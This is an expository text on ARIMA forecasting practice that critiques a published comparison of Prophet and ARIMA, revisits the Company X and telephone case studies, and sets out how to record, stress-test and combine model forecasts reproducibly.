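Shapiro and Panvelwala describe a rolling evaluation only for Prophet, and their results tables do not include that evaluation. For the retail data, it starts with at least 730 days of history and makes 90-day forecasts from a new origin every 90 days. Applying these settings to all five years would give 12 origins for the ARIMA models as well. Since 90 days is one day short of 13 weeks, each origin would fall one weekday earlier than the last, spreading the origins across the week. With a step of 91 days,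 every forecast would start on the same weekday.

Twelve origins would show whether the automatic model's lead over the weekly model persists at other times of the year. Some uncertainty would remain, because three years of origins include only three Christmases.

### Scaling the errors

The study includes no naive benchmark for either series, so the table cannot show whether any of the ARIMA models was worth fitting. For the share prices, the obvious benchmark is the last price. For the retail data, the benchmark could repeat sales from the last week or from 364 days earlier. The 364-day version keeps the weekdays aligned and includes the yearly cycle. If its RMSE were below 0.27, it would beat every ARIMA model in the table.

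MASE and its squared-error counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), include such a benchmark. However, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that the benchmark's errors usually come from one-step-ahead forecasts, which are much easier to make than forecasts many steps ahead.

For a random walk, the size of the distortion is easy to work out. The one-step error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a flat forecast covers the 252 trading days of a year, its expected mean squared error is

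$$\frac{\sigma^2}{252}\sum_{h=1}^{252}h=126.5\,\sigma^2$$

so its RMSE is about $11.2\sigma$. The RMSSE is then about 11, although no forecast could be expected to do better. Dividing by the naive forecast's error over the same horizons brings the figure back to about 1. An analyst can calculate that error in the training data, or simply give the naive forecast's RMSE for the same test days next to the model's.

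### Testing whether the difference is chance

Shapiro and Panvelwala use the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether the differences in accuracy are statistically significant. For each day, the test takes the difference between two forecasts' squared errors, $d_t=e_{1t}^2-e_{2t}^2$, and divides its average by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}w_k\hat\gamma_k$$

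Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the autocovariance of $d_t$ at lag $k$, and the weights $w_k$ depend on the version of the test. The difference is significant at the 5% level when the statistic is beyond about ±1.96. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the statistic as essentially a robust $t$-statistic. It is robust because the sum in $\hat V$ accounts for the similarity between errors on neighbouring days, which makes them less informative than independent errors.

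The study reports nine tests comparing Prophet with the other models, all significant at the 1% level. The test statistics range from 5.76 to 8.27 for share prices, where Prophet did worse, and from −12.05 to −15.80 for retail sales, where it did better.

These values are probably far too large. The text refers to a correction for serial correlation, but the printed function applies one only when the user sets $h$ above 1, and the printed calls leave it at 1. The sum is then empty and $\hat V$ is the ordinary variance. If $d_t$ has an autocorrelation of $\rho$ at lag 1 that fades geometrically, the true standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$:

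| Autocorrelation of $d_t$ | Factor | Prophet against automatic ARIMA, shares | Same, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the printed code) | 1 | 8.25 | −13.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| 0.96 | 7 | 1.2 | −1.9 |

The forecast errors for the share prices quite likely have an autocorrelation above 0.9, because a flat forecast that is 10% too low on Tuesday will usually be about 10% too low on Wednesday. The retail result is more secure, because the difference is larger and the weekday swings make the errors less alike from day to day.

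A reader who tried to correct the code by setting $h$ to 3 or more would get an error, because the function then multiplies two arrays of different lengths. Even if this were fixed, the estimate $\hat V$ could be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently for forecasts several steps ahead. The printed function then uses the ordinary variance instead, which again ignores the serial correlation. Harvey and colleagues examine alternatives, including estimators that are always positive.

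Forecasting from a single origin is a more basic problem, and no choice of $h$ solves it. The test is designed for a series of forecasts at one horizon, such as 90 days ahead from many dates, but the 365 retail errors each have a different horizon.

Even if the Diebold-Mariano test were valid here, a significant result would show only that Prophet's forecasts for 2017 were better than ARIMA's, not that Prophet is the better model of retail sales. According to *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models, and there are simpler and more convincing full-sample methods for comparing models.

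Running nine tests also calls for a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0056 instead of 0.05. Since every test involves Prophet, none measures the difference between the automatic and the weekly ARIMA model.

### Rebuilding the study from its text

Shapiro and Panvelwala set out to provide a template for reproducible forecasting. They print their code, name their data sources, fix the random seeds and give the dates of the split, which is more than most forecasting papers do. Even so, several details conflict:

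| Detail | As reported | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic orders | (3,1,3) and (2,1,3) | The printed search tries no order above 2 |
| Share-price observations | 2,609 | This is the number of weekdays from 2015 to 2024; the US market was open on about 2,516 of them |
| Date of the price download | 15 December 2024 | The data run to 31 December 2024 |
| Retail sales | Sums of units sold | The minimum is 316.51 and the maximum 2,302.92 |
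| Manual retail models | Fitted "on the differenced series" | The printed code passes in the undifferenced logarithms |
| Software versions | "Exact" versions in an environment file | The file sets only minimum versions |
| Prophet's intervals | 95% | The printed code leaves Prophet at its default, which is 80% |

The search limit matters most for the ARIMA comparison. The printed code searches 27 combinations of $p$, $d$ and $q$ and compares their AIC, which isn't valid across different values of $d$. These combinations don't include the (2,1,3) model that produced the best ARIMA result on the retail data. If the code returned (2,1,2) instead, the RMSE of "automatic ARIMA" would be 0.3503 and the weekly model would be more accurate, which would resolve the puzzle about the seasonal terms.

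The remark about differencing leaves two possible models, both of which would be labelled "ARIMA(1,1,1)". If Shapiro and Panvelwala fitted the manual models to the logarithms directly, as in the code, they differenced the series once. If they differenced the series first and then fitted a model with $d=1$, they differenced it twice, and the long-run forecasts slope instead of levelling off.

If a study specifies only minimum software versions, readers may install newer versions than the study used. The study dates from January 2026, and its file requires prophet 1.1.5 or later. pepy.tech's *prophet* lists version 1.5.0, released on 5 October 2026, as the latest, so a reader who follows the file now would normally install a version that did not exist when the study appeared. The same applies to statsmodels, which estimates the ARIMA models.

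Prophet's retail intervals contained 83.8% of the outcomes, which Shapiro and Panvelwala interpret as somewhat too narrow for 95% intervals. If they were 80% intervals, that coverage would be slightly higher than intended.

The largest discrepancy is in the share prices. Tesla's split-adjusted closing price, which the printed code requests, was below $30 on every trading day from 2015 to 2019. That is half of the sample, so the median should be close to $30, but the study's summary gives a median of $183.94 and a lower quartile of $88.04.

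The forecast errors are also inconsistent with the real prices. Tesla ended 2023 at about $248, fell to $142 in April 2024 and reached $480 in December. A nearly flat forecast from the end of 2023 would have errors of −0.56 and 0.66 in logarithms on those two days, and could not have an RMSE of 0.064 for the whole year. The reported figures are therefore not evidence about forecasting Tesla's shares, whatever series produced them. The retail figures are at least consistent with one another, since the ratio of MAE to MAPE implies daily sales of about 1,000 units, close to the reported average of 1,047.

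The appendices do not resolve these conflicts. They contain one simulated series of random marketing spending figures, which illustrates a Prophet option and is not used in the reported comparison. The code for the results tables has the error figures typed in, so running it reproduces the published tables without fitting a model.

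## What happens when different analysts model the same series

In 1973, Chatfield and Prothero published a case study in which they followed the Box-Jenkins steps to forecast the coming year's monthly sales for an engineering firm identified only as Company X. They thought the resulting forecasts were far too high. In the printed discussion, G. Tunnicliffe Wilson blamed their use of logarithms and got better forecasts with another transformation. Box and Jenkins replied the same year and also favoured a different transformation. Prothero's doctoral thesis, *Box-Jenkins seasonal forecasting* (1975), re-examines the case in enough detail to separate the effect of the transformation from that of the orders.

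### Four models for Company X

The firm supplied 77 months of data, from January 1965 to May 1971. Sales peaked every November and were lowest between April and June. The annual total rose from 1,762 in 1965 to 5,868 in 1970. Because the seasonal swings grew with the level, Chatfield and Prothero took logs, then applied one first difference and one seasonal difference. The first three autocorrelations of the differenced series were −0.58, 0.36 and −0.22. Each is about −0.6 times the one before, which suggested one autoregressive term. A large autocorrelation at lag 12 and a small one at lag 24 suggested one seasonal moving-average term.

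This reasoning led them to an ARIMA(1,1,0)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ model. After seeing its forecasts, they tried three other models with the same differencing and two coefficients each, all of which can produce similar autocorrelations. Prothero compared the four on their fit to the whole series. To compare their forecasts, he re-estimated the models from the first 60 months and forecast the remaining 17. The errors below are in base-10 logarithms.

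| Orders, on logged sales | Residual variance | Residual test (fails above 48.6) | MSE, 1 month ahead | MSE, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ | 0.00523 | 29.1 | 0.0060 | 0.0065 |
| (1,1,0)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ | 0.00659 | 38.6 | 0.0105 | 0.0117 |
| (0,1,1)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ | 0.00694 | 35.9 | 0.0107 | 0.0114 |
| (0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ | 0.00539 | 33.9 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 |

All four models pass the residual test. The two with a seasonal moving-average term give almost the same forecasts, and so do the two with a seasonal autoregressive term. The forecasts here therefore depend heavily on the seasonal term and hardly at all on the non-seasonal term. For November 1971, six months after the data end, the first model forecasts 1,221 and the second 992.

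The first model beats the second on every figure in the table. Both have two coefficients, so the residual variances imply an AICc about 15 lower for the first model, which is a large difference. Prothero still preferred the second because its forecasts looked reasonable and depended less on the month they started from, but he was dissatisfied with having to choose on subjective grounds.

### The transformation and the seasonal term

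Wilson kept the orders of the first model but replaced the logarithm with a power of sales, $y^\lambda$, and estimated $\lambda$ from the data. These powers belong to the Box-Cox family of transformations, in which $\lambda=1$ leaves the data unchanged and $\lambda=0$ means taking logs. Prothero estimated $\lambda$ as 0.23 from all 77 months.

The data file *chatfield-Figure_1.3*, which accompanies a textbook by Chatfield, includes the next six months of sales. They allow a comparison of the forecasts made in May 1971:

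| 1971 | Actual sales | Logs, seasonal MA | Logs, seasonal AR | Power 0.23, seasonal MA | Same month of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 260 | 286 | 254 | 275 | 257 |
| July | 304 | 437 | 364 | 399 | 324 |
| August | 390 | 562 | 452 | 493 | 404 |
| September | 614 | 881 | 705 | 734 | 677 |
| October | 783 | 1,148 | 944 | 929 | 858 |
| November | 872 | 1,221 | 992 | 980 | 895 |
| Mean absolute error | | 219 | 83 | 98 | 33 |

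All three ARIMA models have a non-seasonal autoregressive term and both regular and seasonal differencing. For the seasonal autoregressive model, Prothero quotes only the August and November forecasts, so the other four come from applying the printed coefficients to the data.

Changing only the transformation cuts the average error by 55%, and changing only the seasonal term cuts it by 62%. Changing both would have cut it to roughly 60, assuming the coefficients of the seasonal autoregressive model are about the same on the power scale. Wilson was right that the logs contributed to the bad forecasts, but most of their effect came in combination with the seasonal moving-average term.

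The reason is in the early data. November sales were 8.3 times May sales in 1965 and 6.5 times in 1967, but only 3.6 times in 1969 and 4.7 times in 1970. A model of logged sales carries such ratios forward. The seasonal autoregressive model uses only the last two years, with weights of about 53% and 47%. The seasonal moving-average model has a coefficient of −0.81, so it gives roughly 19% of the weight to 1970, 15% to 1969 and less to each earlier year. The remainder goes to the first year, and is about 35% if the software sets the shocks before the sample to zero. The high early ratios therefore raised the seasonal moving-average model's forecast. It put November 1971 sales at 4.5 times May sales, compared with 3.6 times for the seasonal autoregressive model and an actual ratio of 3.2.

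The problem almost disappears on the power scale. The rise from May to November is 1.43 in 1965 and 1.44 in 1970, compared with 2.11 and 1.56 in natural logs, so giving the first year a large weight does little harm.

Logs also make the forecasts sensitive to the last observation when sales are low. If sales in May 1971 had been 299 instead of 272, the log model's forecast for November would have risen by about 80, and the power model's by about 50. This sensitivity probably helps explain why, as Prothero noticed, the log model with the seasonal moving-average term gave very good forecasts from December 1969 and bad ones from May 1970.

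None of these models forecast an end to growth. Sales in the first five months of 1971 were already 0.5% below those of a year earlier, and from June to November they were 5.6% lower. The seasonal naive forecast in the last column, which assumes no growth, was much more accurate than any of the ARIMA forecasts. That was partly luck. A year earlier, when sales from June to November grew by 30%, the same rule had an average error of 131.

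The prediction limits gave some warning. For November, the log model's limits were 322 and 2,120, and the power model's were 587 and 1,373. The actual value of 872 fell well inside both ranges, but the log model's range was too wide to be of much use to a production manager.

### How firm the alternative was

The estimated power $\lambda$ depended on the sample. Wilson estimated 0.34 from the first 60 months. Prothero got 0.23 from all 77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.36. When he dropped the first year, the estimate fell to 0.16 and logs were statistically acceptable again. The choice of orders made much less difference to $\lambda$, since three models with different seasonal terms or differencing all gave estimates between 0.2 and 0.3.

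Wilson also proposed a model that needs no transformation. If sales are a straight trend multiplied by a seasonal factor, $y_t=(a+bt)s_t$, then one seasonal difference gives

$$y_t-y_{t-12}=12b\,s_t$$

which is a fixed seasonal pattern, and a second seasonal difference removes it. The resulting ARIMA(2,0,0)(0,2,2)$_{12}$ is outside the search of `auto.arima`, which allows at most one seasonal difference. Prothero recommended this approach wherever it works, because estimating a power is laborious and the answer can change as data arrive.

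Analysts could also disagree about whether to take a first difference. On the power scale, Prothero compared the ARIMA(1,1,0)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ with an ARIMA(0,0,2)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ that has a constant and no first difference. The standard deviations of their one-step errors differed by only 3%, and both models passed the residual checks. But two years ahead, the model with both first and seasonal differences has prediction limits about three times as wide as the other model's.

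Over the last 17 months, the model without the first difference was slightly more accurate one month ahead, and its squared error was about 25% lower at six and twelve months. The other model implied a squared error of 1.43 at twelve months, but the observed figure was 0.54, which suggests that its forecast limits were too wide. But there were only six forecasts at that horizon, all overlapping, and Prothero did not think this was enough evidence to reject the model.

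Two people could get different forecasts even when using the same orders and transformation. The package that Chatfield and Prothero first used set the unknown starting shocks to zero. Prothero later estimated them by running the model backwards. The forecasts of logged sales hardly changed, but the peaks differed markedly after conversion back to sales.

When he ran the estimation of the power model for more iterations, the seasonal moving-average coefficient moved from −0.80 to −0.97, but none of the twelve monthly forecasts changed by more than about 3%. By Bell's result, this change in the coefficient means a shift from a seasonal pattern that evolves to one that is almost fixed.

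### Transformations on other series

Larger experiments give Wilson's remedy less support than the Company X forecasts do. Nelson and Granger (1979), in *Experience with using the Box-Cox transformation when forecasting economic time series*, took 21 US series and held back the last 20 observations of each. They compared ARIMA forecasts based on the raw data, on logs, and on a power transformation estimated by maximum likelihood. Ten steps ahead, the RMSE of forecasts using the estimated power was on average 12% higher than with logs and 4% higher than with the raw data. One step ahead, the average differences were below 2%.

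One likely reason is that the power is hard to estimate. Across the 21 series, the estimates ran from −1.52 to 6.62. When Nelson and Granger simulated series of 100 observations whose true power was 1, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 0.085 when logs were the right choice.

Their study also shows that the choice of transformation can affect the choice of orders. For one series, net interest, the autocorrelations pointed to an ARIMA(0,1,0) on the log scale and an ARIMA(1,2,0) on the raw data. Two analysts who disagree only about taking logs may therefore difference the series a different number of times, and so produce long-run forecasts of different shapes.

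Proietti and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?*, used 530 monthly series on industrial production and retail turnover. Transforming the data made forecasts one month ahead significantly better for about a fifth of the series, and the logarithm was the useful transformation for most of those. The evidence weakened at longer horizons. For Company X, the gain from a power transformation was larger at the longer horizon. Over the last 17 months of the original data, its mean absolute error was 5% lower than the log model's one month ahead and 36% lower six months ahead. The firm's very fast early growth, about 5% a month by Prothero's estimate, may explain the difference, since few macroeconomic series grow nearly that fast.

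### The telephone data

In their reply, Box and Jenkins pointed to other case studies, including Thompson and Tiao's forecasts of telephone installations and removals in Wisconsin. The data for those forecasts run from January 1951 to October 1966. In *Note on a case-study in Box-Jenkins seasonal forecasting of time series*, Lauritzen (1974) repeated the forecasts for the following 24 months with one change.

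Thompson and Tiao's model for the logarithm of removals had autoregressive terms at lags 3 and 12 and moving-average terms at lags 9, 12 and 13. Lauritzen suspected that these unusual lags came from the calendar, because the number of weekdays in a given month varies from year to year. He replaced the model with a rule that removals per weekday grow by 5% a year. To forecast installations, he kept their model of the ratio between the two series and combined it with the new forecasts of removals.

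Averaging the percentage errors that he lists, without their signs, gives:

| | Thompson and Tiao's models | With the weekday rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removals, first year | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| Removals, second year | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Installations, both years | 7.1% | 5.7% |

Lauritzen devised the rule after the outcomes were known, which calls for some caution, although Thompson and Tiao had mentioned calendar irregularities. The winning rule applies a seasonal difference with a constant to the logarithm of removals per weekday. This is an ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ with drift, so the note does not show a defeat for ARIMA. The gain came from preparing the data differently and then using fewer terms.

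Prothero made a similar comparison with the Holt-Winters method, a form of seasonal exponential smoothing that leaves far fewer decisions to the analyst. He used the Company X series and four others, which covered sales of a food product, US car sales, telephone data and footwear deliveries. Holt-Winters had the lower mean absolute error on three of the five series one step ahead, and on four of the five at longer horizons. For Company X, its error was 12% lower one month ahead and 32% lower six months ahead. Prothero warned against generalising from five short series, and thought that a more experienced analyst might have found better ARIMA models.

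### Experts and automatic rules

Andersen modelled 111 series for the M-Competition of 1982, and Lusk and Neves (1984) independently modelled the same series in *A comparative arima analysis of the 111 series of the makridakis competition*. Their abstract says they compared the two sets of models, the time each series took, and the MAPE of one-step-ahead forecasts for series of different lengths. It gives no figures, so it does not show how often the two analyses chose the same orders or whose forecasts were better.

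The competition results gave little reason to prefer expert modelling. In *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), Everette Gardner, who worked on forecasting for the US Navy, saw no important advantage for the Box-Jenkins method anywhere in the competition. He judged a method by Parzen to be equally robust, and that method could run without an analyst. The automatic program that Makridakis and Hibon used had also roughly matched an expert on some of the series.

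*A comparison of Box-Jenkins and objective methods for determining the order* (1994) used a range of automatic criteria to choose new orders for real non-seasonal series that textbook authors had modelled by hand. According to the abstract, many of the criteria produced models that forecast as well as the hand-made ones or better. The best criteria chose models of similar size to the hand-made ones, but often with different orders. Textbook authors tend to pick series that suit the method they are teaching, which should if anything have helped the hand-made models.

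### Equal averages, different forecasts

Experts and programs can disagree often about the orders of the same series and still produce equally accurate forecasts, because average accuracy is a poor guide to how far apart two forecasts are. These results can therefore make the choice of orders look unreliable, even if the disagreement looks harmless when judged by accuracy.

Suppose that two analysts' forecasts have the same mean squared error and that their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The mean squared gap between the forecasts is then

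$$E\big[(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\big]=2(1-\rho)\,\text{MSE}$$

If two analysts' forecasts each have an RMSE of 20% and their errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, the forecasts typically differ by 12.6%. Even with a correlation of 0.95, they differ by 6.3%. The two analysts are equally accurate, but the amount of stock a firm orders will differ noticeably depending on which forecast it uses. Averaging the forecasts would lower the mean squared error by a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$, or 10% in the first case.

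Averages over many series can hide even larger differences. If one analyst's errors are 10% on half the series and 30% on the other half, and a second analyst's are the reverse, both average 20%. But on every series, one analyst's error is three times the other's.

For Company X, the more accurate model also changed over time. In the 12 six-month-ahead forecasts in the last 17 months of the original data, the log model with a seasonal moving-average term had a mean squared error of 0.0065, against 0.0117 for the one with a seasonal autoregressive term. In November 1971, the moving-average model's forecast was 40% too high, and the autoregressive model's was 14% too high. Including that month changes the averages to 0.0076 and 0.0110, so the moving-average model would still have the better record, even though its forecast was much worse in the year the firm had asked about.

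The effect of a disagreement also depends on which choice the analysts disagree about. Replacing the non-seasonal autoregressive term with a moving-average term barely changed the Company X forecasts. Changing the seasonal term or the transformation changed the November forecast by about 20%, and dropping the first difference cut the width of the forecast limits at two years by two-thirds. The 1994 comparison covers only non-seasonal series, so its reassuring result does not extend to disagreements about seasonal terms. For a series like Company X's, an analyst who reports only one set of forecasts leaves out most of the uncertainty from the choice of model.

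## How to make an ARIMA forecast reproducible and show its sensitivity

Boylan and colleagues tried to reproduce a study in which Miller and Williams forecast monthly series by removing the seasonal pattern, smoothing what was left and putting the pattern back. A seasonal factor of 1.2 for December means that December is 20% above the average month. Miller and Williams argued that shrinking these factors towards 1 before using them improves forecasts. They tested two shrinkage methods, James-Stein and Lemon-Krutchkoff, and gave rules for choosing between them based partly on the skewness of the factors.

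The paper gave no formula for skewness, and there are several. When MATLAB's formula gives a skewness of 1.00 for a set of twelve factors, Excel's gives 1.15 and the one Miller and Williams used gives 0.88. As a result, the rules recommended Lemon-Krutchkoff for 34 of the 55 series with MATLAB's formula, 36 with Excel's and 30 with Miller and Williams's. Miller and Williams had reported 31, so even their own formula did not reproduce their grouping.

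Other gaps mattered more. These are the two teams' MAPEs without any shrinkage, averaged over all 55 series:

| Round | Team A, 1 month | Team A, 18 months | Team B, 1 month | Team B, 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.02% | 10.72% | 7.09% | 12.94% |
| Second, after the authors' clarifications | 8.07% | 10.90% | 6.96% | 12.94% |
| Third, after the teams compared notes | 7.02% | 13.00% | 7.01% | 12.98% |

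Before the third round, Team A adopted Team B's procedure, which meant forecasting from a single origin instead of a rolling one, choosing the smoothing method by in-sample error, and starting the optimiser from the same values as Team B. Those changes raised Team A's 18-month error by 2.1 percentage points. In the third round, neither kind of shrinkage changed the average error by more than 0.43 points, so choices the paper had left open affected the errors about five times as much as the method being tested. These choices also reversed a ranking at one month ahead, where James-Stein shrinkage had lowered Team A's error by 0.12 points in the second round but raised it by 0.43 points in the third.

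On the series where Excel's optimiser missed the best solution, the in-sample squared error was only 1.5% above the minimum, but the MAPE of the forecasts differed from Team A's by up to 2.6 percentage points. After Team B corrected this, the remaining gaps were smaller than the 0.5% to 5% the article reports. No two MAPEs in the article's table differ by more than 0.05 percentage points, or 0.4% of the MAPE itself, so the reported range seems to be these percentage-point gaps multiplied by 100.

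The teams confirmed that Lemon-Krutchkoff shrinkage helps on average, but not that James-Stein shrinkage helps at longer horizons. They found too many exceptions to support the rules for choosing between the two.

Boylan and colleagues recommend publishing both the code and a flowchart of the whole procedure. Rerunning the code makes exact reproduction possible, but it also reproduces any errors. People working from the flowchart have to write new code, which can expose those errors. The flowchart also stays readable after the programming language has gone out of use.

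Makridakis, Assimakopoulos and Spiliotis, who wrote a 2018 article on reproducibility in forecasting research, also point to forecasting competitions as a model. In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (2020), they note that the M4 competition gave others the means to reproduce its submissions. They had registered ten predictions about its results two and a half months before it ended. In *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021), Hyndman wants competitions to publish the submitted forecasts as well as the data. Published forecasts let readers calculate any error measure, including ones the original study left out.

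### What to record

The record of an ARIMA forecast has to cover every step at which a colleague could make a different choice. The orders alone don't specify the data, the transformation, the constant, the estimation method or the software. The search limits determine which models a program could have chosen. If they are recorded, a reader can notice when the reported orders lie outside them, as in Shapiro and Panvelwala's study. The list of rejected candidates shows whether the choice was close.

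Reporting the coefficients and forecasts helps readers locate a discrepancy, even when the code is available. If a colleague gets different coefficients, the cause is in the data, the transformation or the estimation. If the coefficients match but the forecasts differ, the likely causes are the constant, a sign convention or the conversion back to the original units.

The record below is for an invented series of quarterly sales that is short enough to check in a spreadsheet. Here $w_t=y_t-y_{t-4}$ is the change from the same quarter a year earlier.

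| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Sales in thousands of units, file version 3, saved on 15 January 2025. 2020: 80, 95, 120, 105. 2021: 82, 95, 121, 108. 2022: 88, 102, 126, 114. 2023: 91, 103, 128, 114. 2024: 96, 109, 137, 122 |
| Cleaning | No missing values, no outliers removed, no calendar adjustment |
| Transformation | None |
| Seasonal period | 4 |
| Orders | ARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ |
| Constant | Included in the equation for $w_t$ |
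| Fitted equation | $w_t=1.4963+0.7064\,w_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$ |
| Estimation | Conditional least squares on the last 15 values of $w_t$. Shock variance 5.106, the sum of squared residuals divided by 13 |
| Software | R 4.5.1, function `lm`. No random numbers used |
| Search | Five candidates, listed before fitting. Chosen by lowest residual standard deviation |
| Rejected | The same model without a constant; (0,1,0)(0,1,0)$_4$; (0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ with and without a constant |
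| Forecast origin | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Forecasts for 2025 | 103.15, 115.54, 143.12, 127.82 |
| 95% interval, fourth quarter | 121.8 to 133.9, assuming normal shocks and known coefficients |
| Evaluation | MAE over the four quarters of 2025, without re-estimation |

Readers can use the fitted equation to check the first forecast. The last yearly change is 8, so the forecast for the next is 1.4963 + 0.7064 × 8 = 7.15, and adding the 96 sold in the first quarter of 2024 gives 103.15. The equation also shows which constant is meant, since a program could report this model's constant as 1.50, as a mean yearly change of 5.10 or as a drift of 1.27 per quarter.

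The transformation entry is necessary even when it is "none", and "logarithm" alone is not specific enough. For example, Shapiro and Panvelwala's printed code adds 1 to retail sales before taking logs. With sales of about 1,000 a day this hardly matters, but for a product that sells two or three units a day it changes the series considerably.

In *Reproducibility in the International Journal of Forecasting*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) also recommends that research code come with a contact person, the expected running time, and a list showing which script produces each table and figure. If the data cannot be shared, authors should name the provider and version and explain how to get access. The version is especially important for official statistics, because agencies revise them. Rostami-Tabar also suggests including intermediate datasets. In ARIMA work, that would mean saving the cleaned and transformed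 series, so that a reader can check the model without repeating the preparation.

### A sensitivity table

A complete record lets others reproduce the forecast, but it does not show whether another reasonable model would have led to a different conclusion. The forecaster can check this most easily, having already fitted the rejected models.

In the invented example, suppose that sales in 2025 turn out to be 102, 116, 140 and 124, or 482 in total, up from 464 in 2024. The five candidates compare as follows:

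| Model | Residual standard deviation | Fourth quarter | 95% interval | Total for 2025 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ with constant, as recorded | 2.26 | 127.8 | 121.8–133.9 | 489.6 | 2.1 |
| (1,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ | 2.36 | 129.1 | 120.3–138.0 | 493.8 | 2.9 |
| (0,1,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ | 2.28 | 130.0 | 121.1–138.9 | 496.0 | 3.5 |
| (0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$ with constant | 2.88 | 126.0 | 120.4–131.6 | 480.0 | 2.0 |
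| (0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_4$, the seasonal naive forecast | 4.87 | 122.0 | 112.4–131.6 | 464.0 | 4.5 |

The first three models fit almost equally well, with residual standard deviations within 5% of each other. Their forecasts of growth over 2024 range from 26 to 32. If the firm has to rent more storage when annual sales exceed 485, all three forecasts support renting. The fourth model's forecast does not, and it had the lowest error in 2025 even though the model's residual standard deviation is 27% above the recorded model's. Four outcomes from one origin are too few to show that the fourth model is better, but they do show that the decision to rent depends on how long the recent fast growth lasts. The firm could not have learned this from the recorded forecast alone.

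Which models the table includes matters more than how many. Five models that differ only in $p$ and $q$ will often give nearly the same forecasts and make the result look more robust than it is. A useful table includes a naive benchmark and varies the transformation, the differencing, the constant and the seasonal specification, because competent analysts disagree about these choices and they affect forecasts at the horizon in question. Following the example of the M4 organisers, the forecaster should fix the list of models before seeing any test errors, because it is otherwise easy to leave out those that contradict the conclusion.

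### Averaging the candidates

A forecaster who needs one number does not have to pick one model. A combined forecast is a weighted average,

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i\,\hat y_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

With equal weights, the five forecasts for the fourth quarter average 127.0. The averaged forecasts for 2025 have an MAE of 1.9, lower than any single model's, because the seasonal naive forecasts were too low in every quarter and the first-differenced model's forecasts were too high.

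Akaike weights depend on how well each model fits. They can cover only the four models without a first difference, because AICc values should not be compared across different levels of differencing. Calculated on the same 15 yearly changes, the weights are 59% for the autoregressive model without a constant, 39% for the recorded model, 2% for the average-growth model and almost nothing for the seasonal naive forecast. Most of the weight therefore goes to the two models that carry recent growth forward, and the combined forecast for the fourth quarter is 128.5, which is further from the outcome of 124 than the equal-weight average.

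The evidence on the two kinds of weights is mixed. *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights* (Kolassa, 2011) tested both kinds on data from the first and third M competitions. Weighted combinations improved on choosing a single model, but neither kind of combination consistently beat the other, and simple averages sometimes did worse than the single model with the best score. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tried five ways of estimating weights, and only two stood out as more accurate than the simple average.

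Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, measured the gains on 4,004 series from the same two competitions. Their main error measure was the symmetric MAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the outcome and the forecast. For exponential smoothing, Akaike weights reduced it from 13.90% to 13.60%. They did not try these weights on ARIMA, arguing that there are infinitely many ARIMA models. Search limits would make the number finite, but the problem of comparing models with different levels of differencing would remain.

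Bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, avoids that problem. It creates artificial versions of the series and lets a program choose a model for each:

1. Apply a power transformation, and split the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder.
2. Build a new remainder by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive values from the old one. Using blocks preserves most of the autocorrelation.
3. Add the trend and the seasonal pattern back, and undo the transformation.
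4. Repeat until there are $B$ artificial series. Petropoulos and colleagues used 99.
5. Run the automatic search on the original and on each artificial series, forecast each one and average the results.

With a plain average, the bagged forecast is

$$\hat y_{\text{bag}}=\frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{b=0}^{B}\hat y^{(b)}$$

where $b=0$ is the original series. Petropoulos and colleagues used a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme forecasts. In a variant that they call bootstrap model combination, the artificial series serve only to choose the orders. If the program picks a certain set of orders for $n_i$ of the 100 series, that model is fitted to the original data and its forecast gets a weight of $n_i/100$.

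To find out why bagging works, they also ran versions that varied only the data or only the coefficients. The results for ARIMA were:

| Method | What varies | Symmetric MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One automatically chosen model | nothing | 14.71% | 1.246 |
| Bagging | data, orders and coefficients | 14.04% | 1.210 |
| Bootstrap model combination | orders | 13.99% | 1.200 |
| Fixed orders and coefficients | data | 14.48% | 1.233 |
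| Fixed orders | coefficients | 14.45% | 1.318 |

Varying only the orders reduced the error by 4.9%, slightly more than full bagging did, so for these series most of the benefit came from not relying on a single choice of orders. Bagging cut the error by 7.7% on the monthly series of the third competition but raised it by 1.6% on the yearly ones. Bootstrap model combination had a lower symmetric MAPE than the single model in all seven groups of series.

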